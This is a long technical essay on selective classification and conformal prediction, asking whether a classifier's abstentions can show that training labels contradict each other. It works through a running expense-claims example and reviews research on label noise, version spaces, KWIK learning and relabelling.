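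Guan and Tibshirani simulated 1,500 test cases, a third of which were outliers belonging to neither training class. With a coverage target of 95%, BCOPS returned an empty set for 84% of the outliers. A version that only compared the training classes with each other, much as label probabilities do, returned an empty set for 20% of them, and a version that used only the density of each class's examples around a case did so for 46%.

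Even so, an empty set from BCOPS doesn't necessarily mean that the case is an outlier. If the new cases come from the same mix as the training data, f_k(x)/f_new(x) is the probability of label k for that case divided by the label's overall share. For each label, BCOPS then ranks cases in the same order as that label's probability would. For example, if half of the expense claims in each group have the label "pay" and the estimates are accurate, BCOPS would give the contested claims both labels at a permitted miss rate of 5% and empty sets at 15%, as in the table.

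Angelopoulos and Bates describe a cleaner solution, in which a separate detector checks for unfamiliar inputs and the system returns an empty set when the detector flags one. All other inputs go to a conformal-style procedure that always returns at least one label. The operator can limit false alarms to, say, 5% of familiar inputs, and label sets that omit the correct label to 10% of the rest. An empty set from this system always means that the detector flagged the input, though the detector may still be wrong. The contested claims should mostly get past the detector, because they resemble the training data.

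### Calibration with corrupted labels

Calibration assumes that the recorded labels are correct. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) points out that if some are wrong, the guarantee covers the recorded labels but does not automatically extend to the true ones.

In practice, sets calibrated on partly wrong labels usually still contain the true label as often as intended, and may contain it more often. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, used photographs that about 50 people had labelled. They calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the images, and checked how often the sets contained the majority's label. With a target of 90%, the sets contained it about 93% of the time, and they were larger than with clean labels. Wrong labels tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold and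 let more labels into each set.

How much larger the sets get depends on whether the share of bad labels exceeds the permitted miss rate. Penso and colleagues give an equation that explains why. Suppose that a share ε of the calibration labels are random draws from the full list of labels. Let F be the share of sets that contain the true label, and G the share of the label list that an average set contains, which is also the probability that it contains a random label. Calibration then finds the threshold at which

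(1 − ε)F + εG = 1 − α.

With 5% random labels and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the sets can miss every random label and still meet the target. G stays near zero and F rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. Einbinder and colleagues found about 94% in a very similar simulation. With 20% random labels, even perfect sets would match only 80% of the recorded labels. To reach 90%, the sets must also include half of the random labels, so an average set has to contain half of the label list.

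Penso and colleagues measured almost exactly this with 20% random labels and a 90% target. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the mean set size rose from 3.6 to about 501. It rose from 2.0 to 50.1 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.9 to 5.1 on CIFAR-10. Set coverage was close to 100% in each case.

An effect of that size would be hard for an auditor to miss when looking at a long list of labels, but in other settings it can be tiny. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) reports an experiment on Californian census data with 20% of the labels corrupted. Ordinary calibration gave a mean set size of 1.54 and a set coverage of 93.1%, while a method that corrected for the noise gave 1.47 and 90.7%. Without the corrected figures, 1.54 would not have looked suspicious.

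These results all concern labels that are wrong more or less at random. Einbinder and colleagues found that set coverage fell below the target when they relabeled examples of the rarest class as the most common one, which they compare to annotators marking abnormal medical cases as normal. They also prove that for any kind of label corruption, some score makes set coverage worse.

Two offices with opposite rules can break the guarantee for the true labels without producing any unusual scores. Suppose one office sent 900 of the contested claims, the other sent 100, and the permitted miss rate is 5%. The threshold is then 0.1, and every contested claim gets only the label the larger office would have chosen. The sets cover 97.2% of the recorded labels. But if the smaller office was following company policy, all 1,000 answers are wrong and the sets cover 88.2% of the correct labels, well below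 the promised 95%. The system does not abstain on any claim. At a permitted miss rate of 15%, it would return an empty set for all 1,000.

Corrupted training labels can also make a system abstain less often when it should abstain. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) randomly changed training labels before running BCOPS on two synthetic datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For MNIST, they trained on 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as outliers. In all three experiments, the abstention rate on outliers dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered as noise increased. Coverage of the known classes mostly stayed at or above the 95% target, but they suspect this was because the prediction sets for the ten-class synthetic data and MNIST included most or all of the classes.

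The early drop is probably the same threshold effect. BCOPS has to include class k for 95% of the examples labeled k. Once more than about 5% of those examples are mislabeled, it has to accept cases that look atypical of k, and it accepts outliers along with them. The recovery is harder to explain. For the two-class dataset, Barreto de Farias and de Castro suggest that heavy noise swaps the labels, leaving two clean classes with exchanged names. However, their corruption rule draws the new label from all the classes, including the original one, so the heaviest noise would randomize the labels rather than swap them. Heavy noise may instead make every class look like the whole training set, which BCOPS can still tell apart from the outliers.

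Either way, a company that expected bad labels to produce more empty sets could find fewer of them.

### What set size can diagnose

An auditor needs to know how the operator calibrated the predictor before blaming the labels for a high abstention rate. Singh and colleagues compared methods on 15 datasets in which one of two classes was rarer, including credit-card fraud and truck-component failures. The standard method, set to include the true label in 90% of cases overall, abstained on 12.5% of cases on average. It included the rare class's label in only 30.5% of the cases where that label was correct, because high coverage of the common class offset the misses. Calibrating each class separately, with the same data and models, raised this figure to 92.2% but roughly tripled the abstention rate, to 38.3%.

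The average hides a similar imbalance in the expense claims. At a permitted miss rate of 15%, set coverage is 98% on the routine claims and 0% on the contested ones, yet the 88.2% average still satisfies the guarantee. Checking set coverage within groups of claims would expose the problem, but only if the auditor knows which groups to check.

Set size also does little to show whether uncertainty comes from noisy labels (aleatoric) or a lack of training data (epistemic). Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that conformal predictors usually rely on classifiers that can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting set size to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. It adds that set size is a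 coarse measure when there are few classes. With two classes, a set can contain only zero, one or two labels.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, demonstrate the difficulty using two clusters of points, one per class, and a test point halfway between them. When the clusters are far apart, the classification of the test point is uncertain because there are no examples nearby. As the clusters move together, there are more examples nearby, but the classes overlap. The classifier's output at the test point stays an even split throughout.

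They propose measuring how easily the classifier changes its mind. Let w be the probability it gives to a label, and w′ the probability after it has also trained on the test case with that label attached. They call the difference w′ − w formability. For a Bayesian model, which averages over all the classifiers that fit the data plausibly, they prove that

Var(p) = w(w′ − w),

where Var(p) is the variance of the label's probability across those classifiers. A large variance means that the plausible classifiers disagree and more data could settle the matter.

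A counting model shows the difference. Suppose it starts with "pay" and "refuse" equally likely and has seen four similar claims, two with each label. One more "pay" would raise its probability of "pay" from 0.5 to 0.57. If it has seen 1,000 similar claims, 500 with each label, one more would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.5005. The model could return both labels in either case, but only in the first would more data of the same kind help much. The measure can therefore rule out a shortage of data as the reason for the contested claims. It cannot separate the two offices from the coin-tossing one, because their labels are evenly split however many the company collects.

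Adding a new fact about each claim can separate the two cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) proves that the reduction in set size after a model receives extra information is a reasonable measure of how informative it was, apart from errors due to the model and the limited calibration data. Suppose the company tells its system which office each claim came from, and the system can then predict every label with probability 0.98. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, the mean set size falls from 1.1 to 1.0, because the contested claims now get one label each. With the coin-tossing office, the mean stays at 1.1.

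At a permitted miss rate of 15%, the same information would raise the mean set size from 0.9 to 1.0, because the disputed claims start with empty sets. The auditor should therefore make the comparison at a miss rate where the disputed claims still get both labels. The comparison also requires a record of which office handled each claim.

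## Can a large number of abstentions prove that no available rule fits the task?

In the expense example, an auditor could not use a selector's log or a conformal predictor's sets to tell two offices with opposite rules from one office that tosses a coin. An auditor can draw a much stronger conclusion by assuming that the labels contain no noise and that one rule on a known list is exactly right. Under these assumptions, there is a limit on how many times a careful learner needs to abstain, and it depends only on the length of the list. If the learner exceeds that limit, at least one of the assumptions is false.

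The evidence that no available rule fits the task is the number of abstentions, not their rate. Sixteen abstentions in 10,000 claims is a rate of 0.16%, which would look excellent in most logs, but sixteen can be enough to prove that no available rule fits.

### Version spaces and perfect selective classification

The version space is the set of candidate rules that fit every labelled example so far. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use it to build a classifier that is never wrong when it answers, an approach they call perfect learning. The classifier answers a case only if all the rules in the version space agree on its label. The true rule is always in the version space, so a unanimous label must be correct.

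No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. Suppose another system answers "pay" on a claim that should be denied under one of the remaining rules. That rule fits all the data, so it could be the true one, in which case the answer would be wrong.

A perfect classifier would be useless if it abstained on nearly everything, but for a finite family H of rules it doesn't have to. Take any group of rules that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of cases. A random training example falls among those cases with probability greater than ε, and whatever label it has, at least one rule in the group gets it wrong. The whole group therefore remains after m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2^|H| such groups, where |H| is the number of rules, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them remains if

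ε = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 16 rules, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the classifier abstains on at most 1.4% of new cases.

This derivation doesn't assume that one of the rules is right, so the 1.4% ceiling holds for any labels that some rule fits. If the classifier abstained on 10% of new cases, the most likely explanation would be that those cases differ from the training examples. Bad labels instead leave the version space empty, which the operator can see before the system handles any new cases.

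Two identical inputs with different labels are enough to empty a version space of deterministic rules. Suppose the company's two offices each receive a taxi receipt for €45, identical in every recorded detail, and one office pays while the other refuses. Any deterministic rule gives both receipts the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

### Counting "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that has no separate training stage. In their framework, called KWIK after the paper's title, cases arrive one at a time in any order, even one that an adversary has chosen. The learner must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know", and it sees the true label only in the second case. For a finite family without noise, they give a simple procedure:

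1. Start with all |H| rules.
2. For each new case, collect the labels that the remaining rules give it.
3. If there is only one label, return it.
4. If there is more than one, return "I don't know", look at the true label, and delete every rule that gave a different one.

Each "I don't know" deletes at least one rule, because the remaining rules gave at least two labels and only one label can be correct. Once a single rule is left, there can be no conflicting labels, so the learner can return "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

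Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With 10 regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times before he can predict every evening's outcome. Memorising the outcome for each possible crowd could take 1,024 "I don't know"s.

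Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that this procedure is nearly identical to El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy. He also describes a family of rules that can require the maximum number of abstentions, in which each rule assigns "yes" to a different single input. With 16 such rules, the learner may have to abstain 15 times before it can identify the "yes" input, whereas a learner that always guessed "no" would make at most one mistake. If the learner sees every label, allowing k mistakes lowers the maximum number of abstentions to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)), which is 8 for 16 rules and one permitted mistake.

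The ceiling also holds only if somebody supplies a label after each abstention. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), the learner sees the label only if it answers. A voice assistant that replies "I do not understand", for example, isn't told what the right answer would have been. If the expense company returned declined claims to its employees without labelling them, the learner could abstain on the same kind of claim forever without eliminating a rule.

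### Sixteen spending limits

Suppose the company's system considers 16 rules. Under each rule, the company pays every claim up to a limit of €10, €20 and so on up to €160, and refuses the rest. If the true limit is €160 and the claims are for €15, €25, €35 and so on, each label eliminates only one rule, and the system abstains 15 times. If each claim instead falls in the middle of the remaining limits, starting with one for €85, the system finds the right rule after only four abstentions.

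A sixteenth "I don't know" would therefore prove that none of the 16 rules is exactly right, provided that the labels are correct and the software works. But with only two labels, Li and colleagues' procedure can never abstain a sixteenth time. Whenever the remaining rules disagree, some give "pay" and others "refuse", so at least one matches the true label and stays. The version space therefore never becomes empty, even if every rule is wrong.

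Suppose the company really pays for meals up to €30 and taxis up to €100. The table compares the original procedure with a version that sees every claim's label and returns "I don't know" once no rules are left.

| Claim | Correct decision | Label only after "I don't know" | Label after every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| €35 meal | refuse | "I don't know"; limits of €10 to €30 remain | "I don't know"; limits of €10 to €30 remain |
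| €65 taxi | pay | "refuse"; limits of €10 to €30 remain | "refuse"; no rule remains |
| €15 taxi | pay | "I don't know"; €20 and €30 remain | "I don't know" |
| €25 taxi | pay | "I don't know"; €30 remains | "I don't know" |

The original procedure settles on a limit of €30 after three abstentions. It then answers every claim, and wrongly rejects every taxi claim between €30 and €100. Someone who looked only at its abstentions would think it had learned the policy.

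After two claims, the second version has ruled out every rule in its family. It declines every later claim, and its sixteenth "I don't know" comes on the seventeenth claim. That count proves that no rule in the family fits, but the empty version space proved it 15 claims earlier. The meal and taxi claims also form a short proof that a person can check by hand, much like the certificates a solver can produce for conflicts between written rules.

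The original procedure would also miss the contradiction between the two offices. Once it has learned that the first €45 taxi receipt should be paid, all the remaining rules give "pay" for the second one, so it answers "pay" and never receives the other office's label. To find this kind of conflict, the company has to check some of the claims that the system answers confidently.

### What the sixteenth abstention refutes

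In the example with meals and taxis, the company follows one consistent policy, so the task is not contradictory. None of the system's rules fits because they cannot treat meals and taxis differently. A richer family with a separate limit for each would have 16 × 16 = 256 rules, including the right one. The general formula would then allow 255 abstentions, but no more than 30 can happen, because each one eliminates at least one of the 16 meal limits or one of the 16 taxi limits.

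The sixteenth "I don't know" therefore shows that at least one of several assumptions is false, but not which one. The family may be too small, somebody may have mistyped a label, the company may have changed its policy halfway through, or the claims may omit a relevant fact.

The auditor can rule out the possibility that the family of rules is too small by using one that contains every possible rule for the recorded facts. With two labels and 16 distinct kinds of claim, this family has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. The system then has to learn the label for each kind of claim separately, which takes 16 abstentions. Only opposite labels on the same kind of claim can empty the version space, so a refutation means that the labels conflict, given the recorded facts. But most real tasks have far too many kinds of input for this to be practical.

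Conflicting labels refute only deterministic rules. Li and colleagues also consider a learner that estimates the probability of each label, as with a biased coin. To get within ε of the true probability with a failure rate of at most δ, it needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations, and it returns "I don't know" while it collects them. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. On the company's contested claims, the learner would abstain 738 times and then report a probability of about 0.5, whether the labels came from two opposed offices or from one that tossed a coin. These abstentions are a normal part of learning and aren't evidence against the rule.

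### Families with infinitely many rules

Some families of rules are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane into two classes. For these, |H| − 1 sets no limit, and a system may abstain on everything even when a perfect rule is available. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the two classes are arcs that bulge towards each other, and many straight lines separate them perfectly. However many examples the system has seen, for almost any new point, some line fits them all but cuts off the part of the arc containing that point. That line and a perfect one put the point in different classes, so the system abstains, and its coverage is zero.

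Coverage is much better for more ordinary data. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the abstention rate for linear classifiers shrinks towards zero as training examples accumulate. They also give an efficient way to check whether the remaining lines agree about a new point. The system adds the point to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and tests each time whether any line still fits. It abstains if a line fits in both cases. If no line fits in either case, none fits the original examples, so the test also detects an empty version space.

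A learner choosing from an infinite family of rules can also keep abstaining needlessly without end. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that sees every label, while an adversary inserts correctly labelled cases it has chosen among the ordinary ones. They prove that for one very simple family, if the learner doesn't know how the ordinary cases are distributed, its expected total of mistakes and needless abstentions over T cases grows at least in proportion to √T. A learner that made no mistakes would therefore keep abstaining on ordinary cases even though the right rule was in its family, so no fixed number of abstentions could prove that no available rule fits.

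### When no rule is exactly right

The agnostic theory does not assume that the family contains a perfect rule. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) describes a system that keeps every rule whose error rate on the training data is close to the lowest in the family, and answers only where all these rules agree. With high probability, each of its answers then matches the answer of the best rule in the family, though that answer may be wrong.

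This gives up both the guarantee of zero errors and the possibility of a refutation. The rule with the lowest training error always stays in the set, even if it is wrong half the time, so the set can never be empty. With the 700/300 split of contested expense claims and enough data, the system would answer all 1,000 by the larger office's rule. If the offices sent 500 each, it would keep rules that follow either office and abstain on the contested claims indefinitely, as it would with the coin-tossing office.

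The theory also includes a wide safety margin in case the training data are unrepresentative. For rules with a single spending limit, 10,000 labelled claims and δ = 0.05, the system keeps every rule whose error rate is within about 20 percentage points of the best. Many of its early abstentions would come from this margin.

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) similarly extend KWIK learning by relaxing the requirement that the learner can represent its environment without error. They find that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

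### A robot that estimates how well it understands

The system can measure how well its best candidate rules explain the data, and raise an alarm if none of them does so well enough. This is a middle way between deleting a rule after one mismatch and keeping the best rule however badly it fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to robots that learn what a person wants by watching them or being pushed by them.

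In their experiments with demonstrations, the robot scores each possible path x by three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance from a table and the distance from a laptop. A candidate objective θ is a list of weights for these features, and Cθ(x) is the resulting cost of the path. The robot models the person as choosing path x with probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β Cθ(x)) / Σ exp(−β Cθ(x′)),

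where the sum covers the paths x′ that the person could have taken. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. If β is very large, the person almost always takes the cheapest path.

Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance and calculated only which objective θ was most probable. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot infers θ and β together. If the person's path scores poorly under every candidate objective, a high β would make that path extremely unlikely, so the probability shifts towards low values of β. They call β the robot's situational confidence and suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. A low β for every θ is the probabilistic counterpart of an empty version space.

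Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. When they were told to keep away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which were not among the robot's features, its confidence was low for every candidate objective.

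Two further tests went less well. In one, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered, so it missed a real gap in its features. In the other test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. By the robot's measure, the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure, which was close to a false alarm, although all 12 together pointed to the right objective.

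Bobu and colleagues also estimated β from the force of physical corrections. The robot compares the actual push with the gentlest one that would have changed its features by the same amount. If its only feature is the cup's height and somebody pushes mostly sideways, the push is much harder than the change in height required, so the estimate is low. In a test with another 12 people, the estimates were significantly higher when the robot's features included the one people were correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

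A final study compared this method with one that treated every push as fully informative. Twelve participants corrected either the cup's height, which the robot had as a feature, or its tilt, which it did not. The new method produced motion significantly closer to what was desired when participants corrected tilt (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when they corrected height (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as wrong changes they had to undo. They did not report a significant difference in how well the robot completed the task, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores pushes about tilt still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright. The study tested low confidence as a reason to learn less from a push, so it provides little evidence about how well the robot would choose when to stop and ask.

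The most serious limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise in the person's behaviour. The risk grows with the range of objectives the robot can represent, because a wrong one is more likely to fit any single demonstration. A larger set of rules is also harder to refute in the expense example, where two claims ruled out all 16 rules in the smaller set, but the set of 256 included at least one that fitted the whole policy. The researchers recommend collecting many varied demonstrations, so that no single wrong objective can explain them all.

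Low confidence also has more than one possible cause. The method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a bad model of how people choose their movements. It also assumes the person has consistent preferences. If two people taught the same robot to carry a cup at opposite heights, its confidence would probably fall just as it did when a feature was missing.

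## How can contradictory labels be told apart from noise, a weak model and too little data?

The expense company's auditor still has several possible explanations for the 1,000 declined claims. The two offices may follow opposite rules, a single office may be deciding at random, the model may be too simple, or it may have seen too few examples. The company can rule out some of these with its existing data. But to tell opposite rules from random decisions, it needs new data, usually a second label for some of the same claims.

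### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an oracle that accepts all of the predictor's right answers before any wrong ones. If the predictor would be right on a fraction *a* of all cases, the oracle's accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the selective classifier's accuracy at the same coverage.

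They prove that five terms together limit this gap. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely label for case x, as in Chow's rule, and let q(x) be the probability that the predictor's label matches the recorded one.

- Bayes noise is the average of 1 − p(x) over the answered cases. Even the best possible rule would make this many errors on them.
- Approximation error is the predictor's shortfall from that best rule on the same cases, or the average of p(x) − q(x).
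- Ranking error is the average of q(x) over the cases the system should have answered, minus its average over the cases it did answer.
- Statistical error is C√(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of evaluation cases, C is a constant and δ is the permitted probability that the limit fails.
- The remainder covers imperfect training and changes in the data.

The paper's formula for approximation error doesn't match its verbal description, and the list follows the description. As printed, the formula would give an error of zero to a classifier that always answered "pay", however often that was wrong. In the statistical term, n counts evaluation cases, so a shortage of training examples would instead appear as approximation or ranking error.

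The expense predictor would be right on 9,320 of the 10,000 claims. At 90% coverage, the oracle makes no errors and the real system is right on 98% of its answers, so the gap is 2 percentage points. The gap would be the same if the offices agreed, because the system declines every contested claim and the Bayes term counts only answered cases. At 95% coverage, the system answers half of the contested claims. The Bayes term rises to 4.5%, compared with 2% if the offices agreed, but the gap rises only to 2.6 points, because the terms set an upper limit and can add up to more than the gap. An auditor looking for a conflict should therefore calculate the Bayes term with the reject option switched off, which gives 6.8%.

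The Bayes term includes error from both contradictory labels and random outcomes such as coin tosses, so the decomposition can point to a problem with the labels but can't show that the problem is a contradiction.

It is more useful for checking the other explanations. Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms separately. They started with synthetic points that form two interlocking crescents. When they spread the points so that the crescents overlapped, accuracy fell at every level of coverage. When they kept the data fixed and replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network, the gap shrank. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car. To study label noise in real data, they took the CIFAR images on which human annotators disagreed most, and found that groups with more disagreement had lower accuracy-coverage curves. They treated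 all disagreement as noise, whether it arose because an image was blurry or because annotators used different definitions.

The ranking experiments compared ways of producing the confidence score. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, made its confidence scores more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. In another experiment, a second network used the classifier's internal features to predict its mistakes. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the score is ranking cases badly. The improvement was small on CIFAR-10 but considerable on CIFAR-100 when the classifier was an ordinary network. There would be no improvement on the contested expense claims, because no feature of a claim reveals which office labelled it, so the auditor could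 rule out the confidence score as the cause.

The terms also interact. A larger model may improve both the predictions and their ranking, so Rabanser and Papernot warn that an improvement doesn't always have a single cause.

### Networks that learn where the labels are unreliable

A selector normally does its work after training. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, instead let a network abstain while it was still learning. Their deep abstaining classifier has one extra output, a, for the probability of abstaining. Its loss on each training example is

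(1 − a) · H + α · ln(1/(1 − a)),

where H is the usual loss on the ordinary classes and α is the penalty for abstaining. Abstaining reduces the first part and increases the second.

For a group of similar examples with an average loss of H, the best abstention probability is a = 1 − α/H if H is greater than α, and zero otherwise. On the contested expense claims, a network that has learned the even split has an H of ln 2, or about 0.69. On the routine claims, H is about 0.10. With α at 0.2, the network should therefore assign abstaining a probability of about 0.71 for a contested claim and zero for a routine one.

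Thulasidasan and colleagues tested the method on STL-10, a collection of photographs with 5,000 labelled training images. They smudged 10% of these images and gave them random labels. The network trained without abstaining for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. When they switched abstention on, it at first abstained on all but the easiest images. The abstention rate then fell and settled near 10% between epochs 120 and 150. At its best point, the network abstained on most of the smudged test images and very few others. It could name the objects in the same photographs when the smudge was absent.

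The abstentions disappeared after epoch 160, when the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network, and the network began to memorise the random labels. Memorising a label brings H close to zero, so abstaining no longer reduces the training loss. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that with any fixed penalty, enough training drives the abstention rate to zero or one. They recommend using performance on separate validation images to decide when to stop training. An auditor who saw only the finished network might find 10% abstention or none for the same photographs and labels, depending on when training stopped.

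In another experiment, the researchers randomised the label of every monkey in the training set. No single mark identified these images, so the network had to learn what monkeys look like to abstain on them. It abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network labelled many of them with at least 90% confidence, and most of those labels were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have missed these errors.

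These experiments show that a network can learn which inputs come with unreliable labels, but not that it can learn why the labels are unreliable. The researchers already knew the reason because they had randomised the labels themselves.

Later work tried to find out why a classifier abstains. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a deep abstaining classifier on pathology reports from American cancer registries. When identifying where a cancer began, it declined 24% of the reports and got 98.8% of the rest right, while an ordinary classifier that answered everything got 92.0% right. The researchers then used LIME, which estimates which words in a text pushed a classifier towards its decision. The stem "metast", as in "metastasis", was about as common in the breast-cancer reports the classifier got right (47%) as in those it declined (53%). But in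 the declined reports containing the stem, LIME identified it as influential 90% of the time, and in 71% of those cases it counted towards abstaining.

A sensible explanation is that the registries label each cancer by its original site, while a report on a metastasis may describe tissue elsewhere in the body. That suggests a missing variable, such as the patient's earlier reports. A registry could add those reports and see whether the abstentions stop.

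Newer versions of the method are less useful for diagnosis. Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, note that the original loss pushes abstention towards zero. Their loss pulls it towards the operator's estimate of the share of bad labels. With 25% noise in a set of cataract-surgery images, their best method beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.35 points on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions. However, an abstention rate near 25% then partly reflects the operator's estimate, so an auditor can still learn from which images the network declines, but not much from how many.

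Language models can also review labels, with similar limits. *AutoRefine* (2026) tested this by flipping 25% of the labels on two sets of programming work and asking Claude Opus 4.8 to set aside labels it didn't trust. In one set, where a reader could often see the defects in the code, the model set aside 13 of 24 accepted changes mislabeled "abandoned", but only 16 of 73 that programmers really had abandoned. In the other set, where the code gave no sign of whether it would fail, the model set aside 19 of 21 false "fail" labels, but also 20 of 27 true ones. Noise in that set fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, no better than discarding every "fail" label. The contested expense claims resemble this second set, since nothing on a taxi receipt shows which office's decision is wrong.

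Testing with randomly flipped labels may make detection look easier than it is. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that human mistakes tend to depend on visible features, so a network can learn them as ordinary patterns without memorising individual labels. This weakens methods that rely on memorisation to find bad labels. An office that consistently follows the wrong rule is an extreme case of such learnable mistakes.

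### Labelling the same cases again

With one label per claim, some uncertainty is unavoidable. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, define regret as a mismatch between the mistakes a model appears to make during training and those it makes in fact. They prove that the expected regret on a case equals the probability that its label is wrong, given what is known about the case. Training methods that correct for noise can be right on average, but they can't identify the individuals whose predictions are wrong. The only remedies are to make fewer predictions or to relabel cases.

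Their analysis assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. This assumption fails for the 900/100 split if the smaller office was following company policy, and a method that favors the majority label will then keep the wrong labels.

The company can instead change one thing at a time and see what happens to the declined claims. The table gives the expected result when each cause acts alone. "Unrecorded fact" means that both offices apply the same rule but use information the system lacks. For example, both might pay for taxis only after 10 p.m., but the system never receives the time of the ride.

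| Cause | More examples | Larger model | Same clerk relabels | Clerks from both offices relabel | Missing variable added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | fewer abstentions | little change | same label | agree | little change |
| Weak model | little change | fewer abstentions | same label | agree | little change |
| Coin tosses | no change | no change | changes half the time | disagree half the time | none to add |
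| Unrecorded fact | no change | no change | same label | agree | abstentions stop |
| Opposite rules | no change | no change | same label | always disagree | abstentions stop |

The company should count abstentions on new claims, not on the training claims. A larger network might stop abstaining on the training claims only because it had memorised their labels, as the STL-10 network did.

Relabelling a few examples can distinguish contradictory labels from noise. Suppose a clerk relabels ten contested claims and repeats every earlier decision. Coin tosses would produce that result only once in 1,024 tries. If clerks from the two offices then disagree on all ten, the chance of that happening by coin toss is again 1 in 1,024. These twenty decisions separate the two cases, which 10,000 claims labelled once each could not do. The clerks must not remember their earlier decisions, though, and they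 need to see everything they saw the first time. The method also works only for labels that express a judgement, not for recorded facts such as whether the price of copper went up.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset built in this way. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote an explanation for each label, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Agreement started at 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing the labels that annotators rejected on their own second look raised it to 0.50, and it reached 0.69 after the other annotators had checked the labels too.

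The increase to 0.50 is good evidence that many disagreements were mistakes. The further increase is harder to interpret, because removing labels that other people reject will raise agreement even if those labels reflect a sincere minority view. If most of the expense company's checkers came from one office, the same procedure could delete the labels that followed the other office's rule, and the remaining dataset would look clean.

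Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical model for separating the sources of disagreement. They treat the label that person i gives item j on occasion t as depending on five things:

- μⱼ, the shared meaning of the item
- δᵢⱼ, the person's stable interpretation of it
- βⱼ, the item's difficulty
- ρᵢ, the person's general tendencies, such as carelessness
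- σᵢⱼₜ, whatever happened on that occasion, such as a distraction.

Label conflicts caused by offices following opposite rules belong in δ, and labels chosen by coin toss belong in σ. We can separate the two by collecting repeated labels for each item from several people, but not from a single label per item.

They also propose a diagnostic based on whether people accept each other's labels. It models the log-odds that judge k accepts person i's label for item j as a constant plus effects for the person, the judge, the item and the pair of people. If the item effects vary most, people probably share one idea of the truth and find some items hard. If the effects for people and pairs vary most, people probably have different ideas of what is right. On the contested expense claims, clerks would accept labels from their own office and reject the other office's, so almost all the variation would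 be between pairs. If the labels were coin tosses, every pair would agree about half the time, and no effect would stand out.

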